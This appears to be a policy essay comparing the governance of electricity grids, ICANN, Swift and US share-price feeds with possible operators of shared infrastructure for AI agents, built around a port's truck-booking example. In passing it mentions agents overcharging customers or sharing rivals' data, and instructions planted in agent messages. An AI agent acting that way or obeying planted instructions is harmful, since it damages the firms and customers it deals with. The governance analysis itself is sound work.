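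FERC approved those standards in August 2021. They require plant owners to have a cold-weather plan with freeze protection, annual inspections and staff training. Later standards require owners to fix equipment that cannot withstand specified temperatures. When NERC proposed giving existing plants five years to install protection, FERC told it to shorten the deadline. FERC also objected to a clause that let owners exempt themselves for "commercial" reasons. It ordered NERC to write objective criteria and name somebody to review the exemptions.

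An earlier rule would probably have kept many more plants running. It could not have protected the gas wells, because the state regulates them, and Texas did not adopt winter rules for gas supply until August 2022. The Texas legislature also replaced the grid operator's board, although the missing rule was the more obvious failure and the operator's control room had prevented a far worse disaster.

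### Does self-regulation suit competitors?

Macey and colleagues think the failures come from a model of self-regulation that no longer fits the industry. They argue that self-regulation works best when the industry knows much more than the government, companies benefit from policing one another, and the industry wants roughly what the public wants. Monopoly utilities met these conditions fairly well, and customers knew whom to blame when the power went out.

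Competition weakened the second and third conditions. A plant owner that pays for insulation has higher costs than rivals that don't, and may sell less power. When something fails, generators, gas companies and grid operators can blame one another. Established companies also vote on technical rules that affect newcomers' costs. Macey and colleagues would reserve perhaps a third of NERC's board for public representatives and give FERC more authority, while keeping NERC as a technical adviser.

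First and Faugust are lawyers at FERC, though they wrote the article in their own names. They argue that the model has adapted reasonably well, that companies contribute expertise the government would struggle to replace, and that FERC steps in when the companies are too slow. They attribute friction between FERC, NERC and the companies largely to how Congress divided the work. Macey and colleagues concede part of this argument, noting that FERC has trouble matching industry pay for engineers.

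The two articles describe many of the same events but interpret them differently. For example, the inverters that connect solar plants to the grid have sometimes shut down in large numbers at once after an ordinary fault. NERC studied the problem for years without solving it. In 2022 and 2023, FERC ordered NERC to register more of these plants and write new standards, which FERC wants in force well before 2030. First and Faugust conclude from this that oversight works, while Macey and colleagues conclude that NERC needs outside pressure to act.

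The critics have the better case on cold weather. The industry had little trouble adopting the rule about trees, which protected every utility from its neighbours at a modest cost. But it put off winter protection, which cost individual plant owners money, for ten years. During the 2021 storm, power in Texas sold for $9,000 per megawatt-hour, hundreds of times the usual price. Voluntary advice was unlikely to persuade owners to prepare if the chance of earning that much did not.

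But FERC could have ordered a cold-weather standard after 2011. It ordered standards on solar storms in 2013 and on physical attacks in 2014, but for cold weather it only recommended binding rules, repeatedly. This weakens First and Faugust's claim that FERC steps in when NERC is slow. It is also a problem for Macey and colleagues, because FERC did not use the power it had and might not use additional power either.

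### A NERC for AI developers

In a 2024 article for the think tank CEPA, Christopher Covino, an AI and cybersecurity policy adviser, proposed copying NERC for AI. Covino argued that US policy was placing duties on organisations that use AI, such as banks and hospitals, but too few on the companies that develop it. A new government regulator for developers would face strong opposition in Congress, so Covino suggested letting the industry write and enforce standards under the supervision of a technically competent agency. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, could become the AI equivalent of NERC.

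The proposal does well on expertise, since developers know far more about their models than any agency does. Developers also have some reason to police one another, because a disaster at one company could bring strict regulation for all. With only a handful of leading developers, each could fairly easily notice when another cut corners.

However, AI developers compete much more fiercely than utilities did in 1968. They have no captive customers to pay for safety measures, and a developer that delays a product for more testing may lose business to one that doesn't. The industry would probably agree on inexpensive rules against failures that embarrass everyone, but postpone rules that would cost one company a lot. Covino anticipates worries about self-policing and weak standards, and wants strong oversight and a role for civil society. The experience with cold weather suggests the supervising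 agency should also be required to act by a fixed date if the industry does not.

NERC also regulates a different part of the supply chain from the one Covino has in mind. Its standards bind companies that own, operate or use the grid, not the manufacturers of turbines and inverters. A developer that runs its model as an online service resembles a power plant owner, because it can monitor the service and switch it off, while one that publishes a model for others to run is closer to a turbine manufacturer. In a shared layer for AI agents, the layer's operator and the companies whose agents use it would be the closest equivalents of NERC's registered companies. They would include many of the deployers that Covino thinks policy already burdens too heavily.

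Covino accepts that the idea is not ready and notes that the grid's system took decades to develop. The Frontier Model Forum is still where NERC was from 1968 to 2007, when its rules were voluntary. Utilities had an advantage then because everyone could see when the lights went out. AI agents that overcharge customers or share a rival's data might cause a lot of harm before anyone noticed, so an AI version of NERC would need good incident reporting from the start.

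### What a standard for agents could measure

FERC expects a reliability standard to have a specific goal, say clearly who must comply, and give a way to tell whether they have. A rule that agents must "act responsibly" would fail this test. No single number describes a group of agents as well as frequency describes a grid, but some of the grid's other measures have reasonable equivalents at the port:

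| On the grid | At the port | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The gap between the power that areas plan to exchange and what actually flows | The gap between the slots a firm books and those it uses | A firm could send empty trucks to improve its score |
| Whether the grid can survive the sudden loss of any one line or plant | Whether the port can keep working if one vendor's software stops | Firms may not know which model their vendor uses |
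| Whether a company carries out an emergency order in time | The seconds between a stop order and the agent's last action | A drill misses copies of the agent that the firm has not registered |

The port could start with the first measure, because it already has the data. If an agent books 30 slots and cancels 25 just before the hour, 83% of its bookings go unused. A standard might allow 10% of an agent's bookings to go unused over a month, excluding cases where the port was at fault.

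An agent's behavior in a new situation is harder to measure. Engineers can test a gas turbine and expect similar results next year, but a software vendor can replace the model behind an agent overnight. In Vaid's experiments, models also behaved very differently from one another on the same faulty task. A test-based standard would therefore have to apply to a particular version of an agent, and the vendor would have to repeat the tests after each major update.

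The port also has to decide which firms must comply. NERC originally left out many small solar plants because none mattered much individually. FERC changed this after plants with similar equipment kept shutting down together, and NERC now registers many smaller ones. The port could make the same mistake by exempting its 36 small hauliers, so when it decides who is too small to regulate, it should consider the combined size of firms that use the same vendor's agent.

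### Stopping agents without stopping the port

Stock exchanges have a simpler emergency mechanism than the grid. US exchanges pause all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. They pause again at 13% and close for the day at 20%. The first two pauses do not apply in the last 35 minutes of the day. These circuit breakers tripped four times in March 2020. Even a very short pause can help. During the Flash Crash of 2010, a five-second halt in an important futures market gave buyers time to return, and prices there began to recover.

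A circuit breaker of this kind works faster than a person can, and it treats all AI agents alike, so the operator does not have to decide who is at fault. Suppose the port normally handles five booking changes a second. It could pause all bookings for a minute whenever the rate exceeded 100 a second. No haulier would lose its place to another during the pause, and the operator would have time to look for the cause. If one firm's agent was responsible, the operator could suspend that agent and let the others continue. The grid also combines automatic switches with targeted orders.

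The trigger for a pause needs some care. In January 2016, China introduced circuit breakers that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after 7%. They shut the market early on two of the first four trading days, partly because investors rushed to sell before the next halt, and regulators suspended the scheme. This lends some support to Reid and colleagues' advice to keep thresholds secret when agents share a resource. But with secret thresholds, the hauliers would have to trust the port not to pause bookings to suit a favoured firm. The port could publish the kinds of behaviour that lead to a pause and give the exact thresholds to an independent monitor, which would check each pause afterwards.

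Pausing agents can also do more damage than pausing share trading. An investor who waits 15 minutes still owns the same shares, but a booking agent paused after cancelling one slot and before securing another could leave a truck with nowhere to go. A stop order should therefore let agents finish or reverse what they have started, within a strict time limit. The operator also needs to know in advance which services others depend on. Texas cut power to equipment that supplied gas to its own power plants, and a port could make the same mistake by halting the agent that orders fuel for its cranes.

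The port also needs a plan for restarting the agents. If all 40 resumed in the same second, they could recreate the surge that caused the pause. The port would have to readmit them a few at a time, and it should settle the order beforehand because the first firms back would get the best slots.

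## Where does the comparison with electricity break down?

Grid operators need strong powers because companies on the same grid cannot avoid affecting one another. AI agents often have more freedom, since a haulier that dislikes one messaging service can sign up for another the same afternoon. This difference and four others weaken the comparison with electricity, but much more for some parts of the coordination layer than for others. For some parts, the internet's naming system, the Swift network for bank messages and the data feeds for US share prices are closer precedents.

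### Agents can use several layers at once

In Knowledge Problem's *A New Power Grid for a New Technological Era*, Kiesling argues that calling a digital grid "the next internet" is not quite accurate. The internet has layers, so someone who writes a new application doesn't need permission from every company that owns the cables. On a grid, power follows the physics of alternating current regardless of contracts, and a buyer and seller cannot solve congestion or voltage problems between themselves.

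Kiesling writes about electricity, but the same contrast weakens the case for a single operator of shared infrastructure for AI agents. Two agents talking over one service do not disrupt conversations on another, and a firm can list its agent in several directories. Participants can also leave a bad operator, a form of discipline that Kiesling thinks grid operators lack.

This freedom mostly disappears when agents compete for something scarce. Suppose two companies run rival booking systems for the port, one with 60 of the hour's 100 slots and the other with 40. If the first system's customers want 45 slots and the second's want 60, then 15 slots go unused while the second system turns away 20 trucks. A single system would turn away five. The rivals could trade slots, but somebody would have to keep a common record of who holds each slot and decide the original split, which is much of a common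 operator's job.

Having several layers also makes it harder to discipline agents. A power plant that its grid operator disconnects has nowhere else to sell, whereas an agent suspended from one marketplace can keep trading in another unless that marketplace also enforces the suspension. Giving hauliers a choice of operators would therefore protect them better from a bad operator, but leave them more exposed to misconduct by each other's agents.

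Kiesling expects the grid to become more modular, because meters and software make it cheaper to find, measure and pay for small resources such as home batteries. But keeping the grid reliable in real time would still require an operator that can see the whole system and has authority over it. Kiesling therefore asks which functions need central control and which can move to markets and contracts. For AI agents, too, this is probably a better question than whether they need one operator for everything.

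### ICANN and the internet's names

Even the internet has a central list of names. If two registries gave the same web address to different companies, messages would go to the wrong one. ICANN, a nonprofit based in California, decides which address endings (such as .com) exist and which company runs each.

ICANN used to maintain the central records under a contract with the US government. In March 2014 the Commerce Department announced that it would give up its role, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance* notes that the department would not accept a government-led replacement. Companies, technical experts, academics, civil society groups, governments and individual users then wrote the proposals together, according to ICANN (2016). The contract expired on September 30, 2016, and an ICANN affiliate called Public Technical Identifiers took over the work,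 as Digital Watch's *IANA stewardship transition* (2016) records.

Since then, a committee of customers has checked the naming service, and the Empowered Community, a body representing ICANN's main constituencies, has been able to reject budgets and remove directors. Five years later, ICANN (2021) reported that the customers' committee had met all its goals. ICANN was assessing its own reforms, but maintaining the records is a narrow job, and its customers would quickly notice mistakes.

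ICANN has had more trouble with names that are worth a lot of money. In 2016 Nu Dot Co won the right to run .web with a bid of $135 million. Verisign, which runs .com, turned out to have supplied the money. A losing bidder said this broke the rules. ICANN put off deciding whether it did, and in 2021 an independent panel found that the delay had breached ICANN's bylaws.

There may be a similar fight over the .agent domain. CircleID's *OpenAI, Meta and Registry Operators Seek New gTLDs* counts 13 applicants for it in October 2026, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's Charleston Road Registry. Esther Dyson, ICANN's founding chair, advises another applicant, and her *A critical and timely question* quotes its aim of making .agent "community-governed" and "vendor-neutral". An applicant that represents a community can ask ICANN for priority, and Agent Community says an auction is the last resort.

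The company that wins the right to sell .agent addresses would have little power at first, because agents can use .com or any other ending instead. It would have much more if marketplaces came to treat .agent as proof that an agent was trustworthy, because it would then be deciding whose agents the marketplaces admitted.

### Messages reveal what a company is doing

A grid operator can meter a megawatt-hour without knowing what the buyer will use it for. A message between two haulage firms' agents, however, might contain a customer's name, the cargo and the most a firm will pay. An operator that reads these messages could catch planted instructions before they spread, but it would also learn the firms' trade secrets. If the firms encrypt the messages, the operator can still record who sent each one, to whom and when, which is enough to investigate unfair delivery but not to detect planted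 instructions.

This makes neutrality more important than it is on a grid, and it is also a reason not to let one operator see everything.

Swift has carried confidential messages between rival banks since the 1970s. According to PayAtlas, it is a Belgian cooperative, and the institutions that use it own it and elect its board. Nikolaï Boeckx, who heads Swift oversight at Belgium's central bank, writes in Financial Forum's *Swift cooperative oversight group operational risks high-level expectations (HLE)* that the central banks of the G10, a group of large economies, formalised their oversight of Swift in 1997. Belgium's central bank leads the oversight because Swift has its headquarters there. The central banks expect Swift to manage its risks, secure its information, stay reliable, plan its technology and communicate with users.

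These expectations rest on memoranda of understanding. Swift is neither a bank nor a payment system, so the rules for those institutions do not directly apply to it. The overseers want a Belgian law as a "legal backstop". They have managed without one for more than 25 years, presumably in part because many of Swift's owners are banks that central banks already supervise or lend to. The hauliers have no comparable relationship with an authority.

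Swift's best-known failure began outside its own network. In February 2016 thieves broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank, sent payment orders that looked genuine, and stole $81 million. According to Fortune's *Banks Need Tighter SWIFT Security, Central Banks Warn* (2016), the central banks that oversee Swift then told regulators to scrutinise how banks protected their connections to it. AI agents have the same weakness, because someone who takes over a haulier's computers can send messages with the haulier's valid signature. The operator therefore has to set security conditions for participants as well as protect its own system.

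Swift has also had trouble over confidentiality. In 2006 newspapers revealed that it had been giving records of bank transfers to the US Treasury, in response to subpoenas, since shortly after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The National Bank of Belgium, Swift's lead overseer, explained in *Oversight of SWIFT* (2006) that central banks oversaw Swift to protect financial stability. An operator that carries agents' messages would need someone to oversee confidentiality too.

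### Nobody has agreed what good coordination is

Grid operators have some clear targets. They keep the frequency close to 60 hertz, and planners commonly aim for enough power plants that shortages cause power cuts on no more than about one day in ten years. These targets don't determine who should pay, but they help outsiders judge whether an operator is doing its job.

Agent coordination has no such target. The port could count the trucks it unloads, but a market in which agents negotiate contracts might be run for low prices, quick deals or few disputes, and a rule that improves one could worsen another. A single operator would impose one aim on everyone, and it could neglect the shared system for years without anyone being able to prove it.

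Something similar seems to have happened with US share prices. The stock exchanges jointly run data feeds that combine the latest sale and the best offers to buy and sell from every exchange. The law requires this information to be "prompt, accurate, reliable, and fair", but people can easily disagree about what that means. The exchanges also sell their own faster, more detailed feeds, so they have a reason not to improve the shared ones.

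The exchanges also control the committees that run the shared feeds, because only they and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, can vote. As companies bought up exchanges, each exchange kept its vote, so a single company could control four or five votes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, knew of no case in which exchanges with the same owner had voted differently from one another. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq also administer the feeds, so they can see confidential information about customers they would like to sell their own data to.

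Investors and brokers had been able to advise the committees since 2005, when the SEC called advisory committees a useful first step. In 2020 it ordered the exchanges to write a single new plan with three changes. The three largest exchange companies sued, and a federal appeals court ruled in July 2022:

| The SEC's change | The court's decision |
|---|---|
| A third of the votes for investors, brokers, data vendors and listed companies | Struck down |
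| One vote for each exchange company, or two if it handles more than 15% of trading | Upheld |
| An administrator whose owner does not sell its own price data | Upheld |

Judge Henderson (2022), in *The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, explained that the law lets the SEC make self-regulatory organisations act jointly but does not provide for giving that power to anyone else. Exchanges have a legal duty to enforce the securities laws, while investors and data vendors do not, and Congress had given outsiders a separate advisory role. This reasoning depends on the wording of one law, so it would not stop the founders of an agent operator from giving outsiders votes. It suggests that they should grant those votes at the start, because a regulator may lack the power to add them later.

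The exchanges also called the SEC's worry about the administrator "purely theoretical", because the SEC had no example of an exchange misusing customers' data. The court decided that a plausible conflict of interest was enough. FERC faced much the same problem in 1999, when it could not tell whether utilities were favouring their own plants.

Cboe, one of the large exchange companies, objected to the new voting rule. It gets one vote, while four small exchanges have four votes between them, although together they handle only about half as much trading as Cboe does. That gives them roughly eight times as much voting power for each share traded. The SEC kept the rule anyway in its *Order Approving, as Modified, a National Market System Plan* (2024), because it considered the large companies' voting blocs the bigger problem. Outsiders got a broader advisory committee but no votes.

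The plan chose an independent administrator, DataCT, in December 2025. The SEC (2026) approved its fees in June, on condition that it publish data on the feeds every quarter and file a new fee proposal after two years. This is a sensible way to handle a service without an agreed target, because it gives everyone evidence to debate and a set time to debate it.

CTA and UTP (2026) told customers that DataCT will not take over until April 1, 2027. That is nearly seven years after the SEC's first order. SIFMA's *CT Plan Fee Filing* blames the wait on the exchanges' lawsuits and other delays. SIFMA is a trade body for securities firms, many of which buy the data.

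### Agents deal across borders

FERC can approve PJM's rules and protect its market monitor because PJM's lines are all in the United States. An agent in Rotterdam might use an American company's service, on a server in Ireland, to buy from a supplier in Brazil. No regulator has authority over the whole transaction, and a single worldwide operator would have to obey the laws of the country where it was based.

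Swift has had to do this several times. It disconnected Iranian banks in March 2012, when the European Union (EU) required it to, and reconnected many of them in 2016 after the nuclear agreement took effect. In November 2018 the United States restored its sanctions, and Swift suspended some Iranian banks again, although the EU opposed the American policy. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU made Swift disconnect several large Russian banks. By the end of that year, Swift traffic sent to Russia had fallen by 55% and traffic received from Russia by 60%, according to Financial Forum (2023). Some of the fall came from companies that stopped doing business in Russia.

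Unlike Swift, ICANN refused to act against Russia when Ukraine asked it to revoke Russia's address endings, such as .ru. Its chief executive replied that ICANN had "no sanction-levying authority", according to Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine’s request to cut Russia off*. Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask* adds that the request arguably overestimated ICANN's powers. But ICANN was refusing a foreign government, whereas Swift was obeying the law of the place where it is incorporated, so the refusal is weak evidence of what ICANN would do if a US law or court ordered it to cut somebody off.

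If an operator can stop agents in an emergency, a government can order it to stop them for other reasons. A foreign company might reasonably refuse to depend on such an operator, even if its board is neutral. This is a reason to have several operators, each regulated by its own country and connected by common protocols. The problem matters much less for the port, where the slots are all in one place and a national authority could oversee the booking system.

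### Agent protocols change within months

The first US grid operators took control of lines and power plants that would last for decades, but agent protocols are much less settled. Slides from a June 2026 workshop of the ITU (2026), the UN's telecommunications agency, list three projects at the Agentic AI Foundation, which had ten by late October. The slides also show several bodies working separately on agents' identities, with 18 drafts at the ITU alone.

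*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a structure copied from the domain name system. One authority would set policy, registries would keep the records, and registrars would check each agent's hardware before issuing credentials. The proposal reached its sixth version on October 26, 2026, and still has no formal status as a standard. If setting up its governance took as long as reforming the share-price feeds, the technology would probably be obsolete before the administrator started work.

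Giving one operator exclusive control over identity or messaging now would therefore be risky. The operator might choose a poor design, and companies that had built products around it would then resist a better one, much as established members do at PJM.

But the founders of an agent layer have an advantage that FERC lacked. Few companies have invested as much in a particular way of coordinating agents as utilities had in their power plants, so it should be easier to agree now on who votes and who can change the rules. Technical choices can wait, as long as the governance rules do not depend on a particular protocol.

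### Which lessons carry over

Of the tasks involved in running shared infrastructure for AI agents, dividing a scarce resource is the most like running an electricity grid, and writing a message format is the least like it.

| Part of the layer | Closest precedent | What carries over from the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing a scarce resource | Grid operators | Nearly everything, including an independent operator and a monitor with full records |
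| Emergency stops | Grid control rooms | Companies obey first and appeal later, but only where a stopped agent cannot move elsewhere |
| Names and registries | ICANN | One authoritative record for each set of names, kept by a body that does not compete for them |
| Carrying messages | Swift | Equal treatment and protection of confidential data, but not a monopoly |
| Message formats | The Agentic AI Foundation | Very little beyond published rules |

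The port's slots have most of the features that justify a grid operator. When one firm gets a slot, the others can't use it, the hauliers have no second port, and a national regulator could oversee the system. The operator can measure part of its performance by counting trucks. The main difference is that agents and their software change quickly, so the operator would have to revise its rules more often than PJM does.

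A message format has almost none of these features. Two companies can use the same format without taking anything from each other, so rivals can reasonably write one together. Sector-weighted votes and a market monitor would mostly slow them down.

Separating the operator from companies that compete on the system has wider support than the rest of the grid's design. The SEC reached much the same conclusion about share-price data as FERC did about transmission lines, even though data can travel over any number of feeds at once, so the lesson does not depend on the physics of electricity. It applies to any part of the layer where the operator can see rivals' confidential information or decide whose request comes first. The SEC's rule of counting companies with the same owner as one voter should also be useful wherever participants vote, since a large AI developer could easily have several subsidiaries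 in the same system.

A service can also become more like a grid over time. If most customers' agents shopped through one marketplace, sellers would have to stay on it, even though a programmer could copy the software in a few weeks. The marketplace's operator would have power over them much like a utility's power over the independent producers who needed its lines. A practical test is whether a seller that left the marketplace could still reach most of its customers.

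## Who could run the layer for AI agents, and on what terms?

The port's hauliers need one operator to divide the unloading slots. It could be a non-profit like PJM, an AI or cloud company, an industry foundation, a company that the hauliers own, or a public agency. A non-profit under a regulator offers the best protection against favouritism, but it is expensive, and no regulator currently does for AI agents what FERC does for PJM. The founders of such a non-profit would therefore have to write many of FERC's protections into its charter, which sets its powers and who can change them.

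### Five kinds of operator

Each kind has a rough precedent. Huawei controls how agents reach apps in HarmonyOS, the AAIF holds protocols for its members, banks own Swift, and FERC regulates PJM. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a public agency, directs air traffic for competing airlines and rations landing slots at a few crowded US airports. The table shows the usual arrangement for each kind, though founders could change many of the details.

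| | AI or cloud company | Industry foundation | User-owned company | Regulated non-profit | Public agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The company at first, then users through fees | Members, through dues | Users, through fees and share capital | Users, through charges the regulator approves | Taxpayers, users or both |
| Who picks the board? | Shareholders | Members, often with guaranteed seats for the largest | The users | Members or existing directors, under independence rules | The government picks the agency's head |
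| Who can change the rules? | The company | The board or a project's maintainers | The board or a vote of users | The board or members propose, and the regulator decides | The agency, after public consultation |
| Who sees the data? | The company, which may also sell agents | Whoever the foundation hires to run the service | The operator's staff, and the owners if the rules are lax | The operator, the monitor and the regulator | The agency, and perhaps other parts of government |
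| Who can suspend an agent? | The company | Nobody, unless the members agree to it | The operator's staff | The operator, with an appeal | The agency, with an appeal to a court |
| Who can leave? | Any user with an alternative | Any member, who can keep using the published rules | Any user with an alternative, by giving up its share | Any user with an alternative | Nobody, if the law makes the system compulsory |

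Hauliers cannot leave the port's booking system, no matter who runs it, so the last row applies mainly to services, such as messaging and directories, that have competitors.

The best argument for letting a cloud company run the layer is cost. Suppose an independent operator with its own control room, staff and monitor costs $3 million a year. The port handles 250,000 slots a year (100 an hour, ten hours a day, 250 days a year), so the operator would have to charge $12 a slot. A cloud company that already has the machines and engineers might charge $4, or nothing if it hopes to sell the hauliers other software. A non-profit could narrow the gap by serving several ports.

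If the hauliers own the operator, who controls it depends on how they divide the shares. If each firm's stake matched the slots it requests between eight and nine, the four large firms would own 53% and could choose the whole board. If every firm had one vote, the 36 small firms would have 90% of the votes and could decide that firms always take turns.

A public agency has no owners to please, but it depends on politicians for its budget. During the government shutdown in late 2025, the FAA ordered airlines to cut flights at 40 busy airports because it was short of controllers, who were working without pay. An agency would also let the government see every haulier's business, and Chan warns that fear of surveillance may keep people away from government systems. In August 2026 Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said the government had no unified system for identifying AI agents across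 its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

The foundation is probably the weakest candidate for running a booking system, because it would have to hire someone else to run it. If the AAIF did this, the bidders for the contract would probably include some of its largest members.

### If the operator favours an affiliate

Suppose hauliers cancel 12 slots an hour, and each slot goes to the first agent that asks for it. The operator tells one firm's agent about free slots half a second before it tells the others. If that firm gains eight extra slots an hour, each worth $40, it makes $800,000 a year.

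A cloud company is unlikely to own trucks, but it may well sell booking agents. If it favoured its own agent, hauliers would soon notice that this agent got the most slots and buy it, so the company could profit without charging anyone for special treatment. A foundation would have the same problem if it hired one of its members to run the service. If the hauliers owned the operator, the large firms could press for early notice, perhaps by calling it a benefit for high-volume customers.

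A non-profit without affiliates has little motive to do this, though an employee might still favour a former employer. The monitor could catch that by comparing when the operator sent each notice. A public agency is fairly safe too, unless the government also owns a competitor of the hauliers, such as a railway. Hauliers could take the agency to court, but a case might last for years.

### If two groups block a rule

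The hauliers' agents book far more slots than they use, so the operator wants to charge $20 for each unused slot. Suppose users vote in four groups of equal weight (large hauliers, small hauliers, terminals and agent vendors) and a new rule needs two-thirds of the vote. The large hauliers overbook the most, and the vendors don't want to redesign their agents. If everyone in both groups votes no, the rule gets at most half the vote and fails.

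A foundation that voted this way would deadlock. Its members can develop their own version of a published protocol, but they cannot copy the port's slots. The non-profit would also deadlock if its members had a veto like that of PJM's members, unless its board could send the charge straight to a regulator. A user-owned company could leave such rules to its managers, as most companies do, though managers who upset the owners of 53% of the shares might soon lose their jobs.

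A cloud company could introduce the charge the next morning. That speed is an advantage, but a week later the company could also raise the charge to $60 without asking anyone. A public agency could also overrule the two groups, but more slowly, because US agencies normally have to publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to them, which often takes a year or more.

### If a faulty update spreads

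At 7:30 a vendor updates the booking agent that 12 of the hauliers use. Each copy starts to cancel and rebook its slots several times a second, and by 7:35 the other 28 firms can't book anything. Software failures can spread this fast. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, even though the company withdrew it after 78 minutes.

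Any operator with a control room could pause bookings automatically, suspend the faulty agent and readmit the 12 firms gradually. Preparation therefore matters more than ownership during the emergency. The foundation does worst, because without staff to run the system, it can only warn its members and hope that each stops its own agent. A cloud company has good engineers, but it might hesitate if the faulty agent is its own product. A public agency can act quickly if the law gives it emergency powers in advance, as it does for the FAA, which can ground flights nationwide.

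Who owns the layer matters more after the incident, when the 12 firms will want their slots back and the other 28 will want compensation for idle trucks. Under a typical cloud company's terms of service, the company would decide much of this itself, even if its own agent caused the failure. A regulated non-profit or a public agency could send the claims to somebody who had no part in the incident.

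### Antitrust limits on a joint operator

If the hauliers set up an operator together, they have to comply with antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. US courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harm.

AI companies made this a political issue in 2026 by asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption so that they could slow AI development together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and Hanley and Rao called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). In September, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of having already coordinated a slowdown (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic,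 OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

Antitrust experts mostly agree that an exemption is unnecessary. Nearly all of those who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed one, though many wanted guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge their plan. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that AI companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

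The experts were discussing agreements to slow the release of AI, which would leave customers with less to buy. A booking system should be easier to defend than such agreements because it helps a port handle more trucks. The hauliers would still have to avoid using it to fix prices or learn what their rivals charge.

They would also have to be careful about whom they keep out. In 1912 the Supreme Court let a group of railways keep joint ownership of the terminals and bridges that trains needed to pass through St. Louis, but only if they admitted other railways on fair terms. In 1945 it ruled against Associated Press by-laws that let members keep their own competitors out of the news cooperative. A user-owned operator at the port should therefore admit any qualified haulier on the same terms as its founders.

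Safety benefits might not legally justify excluding an agent. One of the Chamber's experts cited National Society of Professional Engineers, a Supreme Court decision that arguably stops agencies and courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. If hauliers agreed to ban a cheap vendor's agent, they would need specific evidence that the agent had disrupted the booking system, rather than a general claim that competition makes agents less safe.

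In July 2026, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) were revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The previous guidelines dated from 2000. Founders who need an answer sooner could ask for a business review letter on their plan.

### US standards and the White House accord

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes three parts: support for industry-led standards, support for open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST helps people write standards, but it does not run a shared system or make anyone join one.

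Its early work on identity also did not address the port's problem. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) focused on how a company should identify the agents in its own systems. The project did not aim to cover external agents from untrusted sources, though later phases might, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*.

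The accord that six AI companies signed at the White House on September 29, 2026 is also voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding". Better controls inside AI companies would make their agents safer for everyone, but the accord mentions future laws only vaguely and gives a haulier no legal claim against an operator that treats it unfairly.

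### EU rules on access

EU law goes further, though its strictest rules apply to very large platforms. Under the Digital Markets Act, the European Commission can designate a company as a "gatekeeper". A gatekeeper may not rank its own products above competitors' on the platforms the Act covers. If it controls a phone's operating system, it must also give other companies' services free access to the features its own services use. The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

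These rules could help a company whose agent needs the same access to a phone as the phone maker's own assistant. They are unlikely to help at the port, because its system has 40 firms and the Commission normally looks for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU.

Ordinary EU competition law is more useful there. In the early 1990s, the ferry company Stena Sealink owned the Welsh port of Holyhead, which a rival ferry company wanted to use. The Commission took the view that a company in this position abuses its dominance if it gives competitors worse access than it gives itself. A booking operator with its own trucks could presumably face a similar case. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, also makes it easier for customers to switch cloud providers, which could help a port replace the company that hosts its system.

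### Could a regulator do what FERC does?

FERC approves a grid operator's rules before they take effect, orders changes, penalises manipulation and protects PJM's monitor from dismissal. No US agency has all these powers over systems for AI agents in general. The FTC could sue an operator for deception if it promised equal treatment and secretly broke that promise. But the FTC could act only after the promise was broken, and it does not routinely approve an operator's charges or board.

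A new federal regulator is unlikely soon. The White House's 2026 plan for AI legislation favours innovation without new regulatory bodies, according to a summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). The plan would also override state AI laws, which would make it harder for a state to regulate the layer instead.

Even if Congress created a regulator, it might not be very independent. Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* reports that a Supreme Court decision left the FTC as dependent on the White House as the Justice Department is. FERC's commissioners have had legal protection from dismissal similar to that of the FTC's, so the decision may weaken their independence too.

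Regulators of particular industries are more promising. At US seaports, the Federal Maritime Commission already has some of FERC's powers. Marine terminal operators may not give anyone an unreasonable preference, and agreements they file with the commission can be exempt from antitrust law. In 2005, terminal operators in Los Angeles and Long Beach used such an agreement to set up PierPass, which charged for daytime truck visits in order to move traffic to nights and weekends. The exemption covers agreements between terminal operators, not between hauliers, so the terminal operators would have to set up the booking system. The commission could hear a haulier's complaint about favouritism, but it would not approve each booking rule in advance.

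In markets without such a regulator, the founders could choose an arbitrator and write the arbitrator's powers into every participant's contract. Courts generally enforce arbitrators' decisions. But an arbitrator cannot demand documents from outsiders or fine a company that never signed, so this is only a partial substitute for FERC.

### Proposals for standards and agent markets

Several people have proposed new institutions for AI in the past two years, but few say who should run shared infrastructure. At the G7 summit in June 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) supports the idea but argues that governments and civil society should take part alongside companies, and that the standards should be enforceable. It also recommends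 that the standards cover companies' behaviour, such as whether they let application developers connect to their systems.

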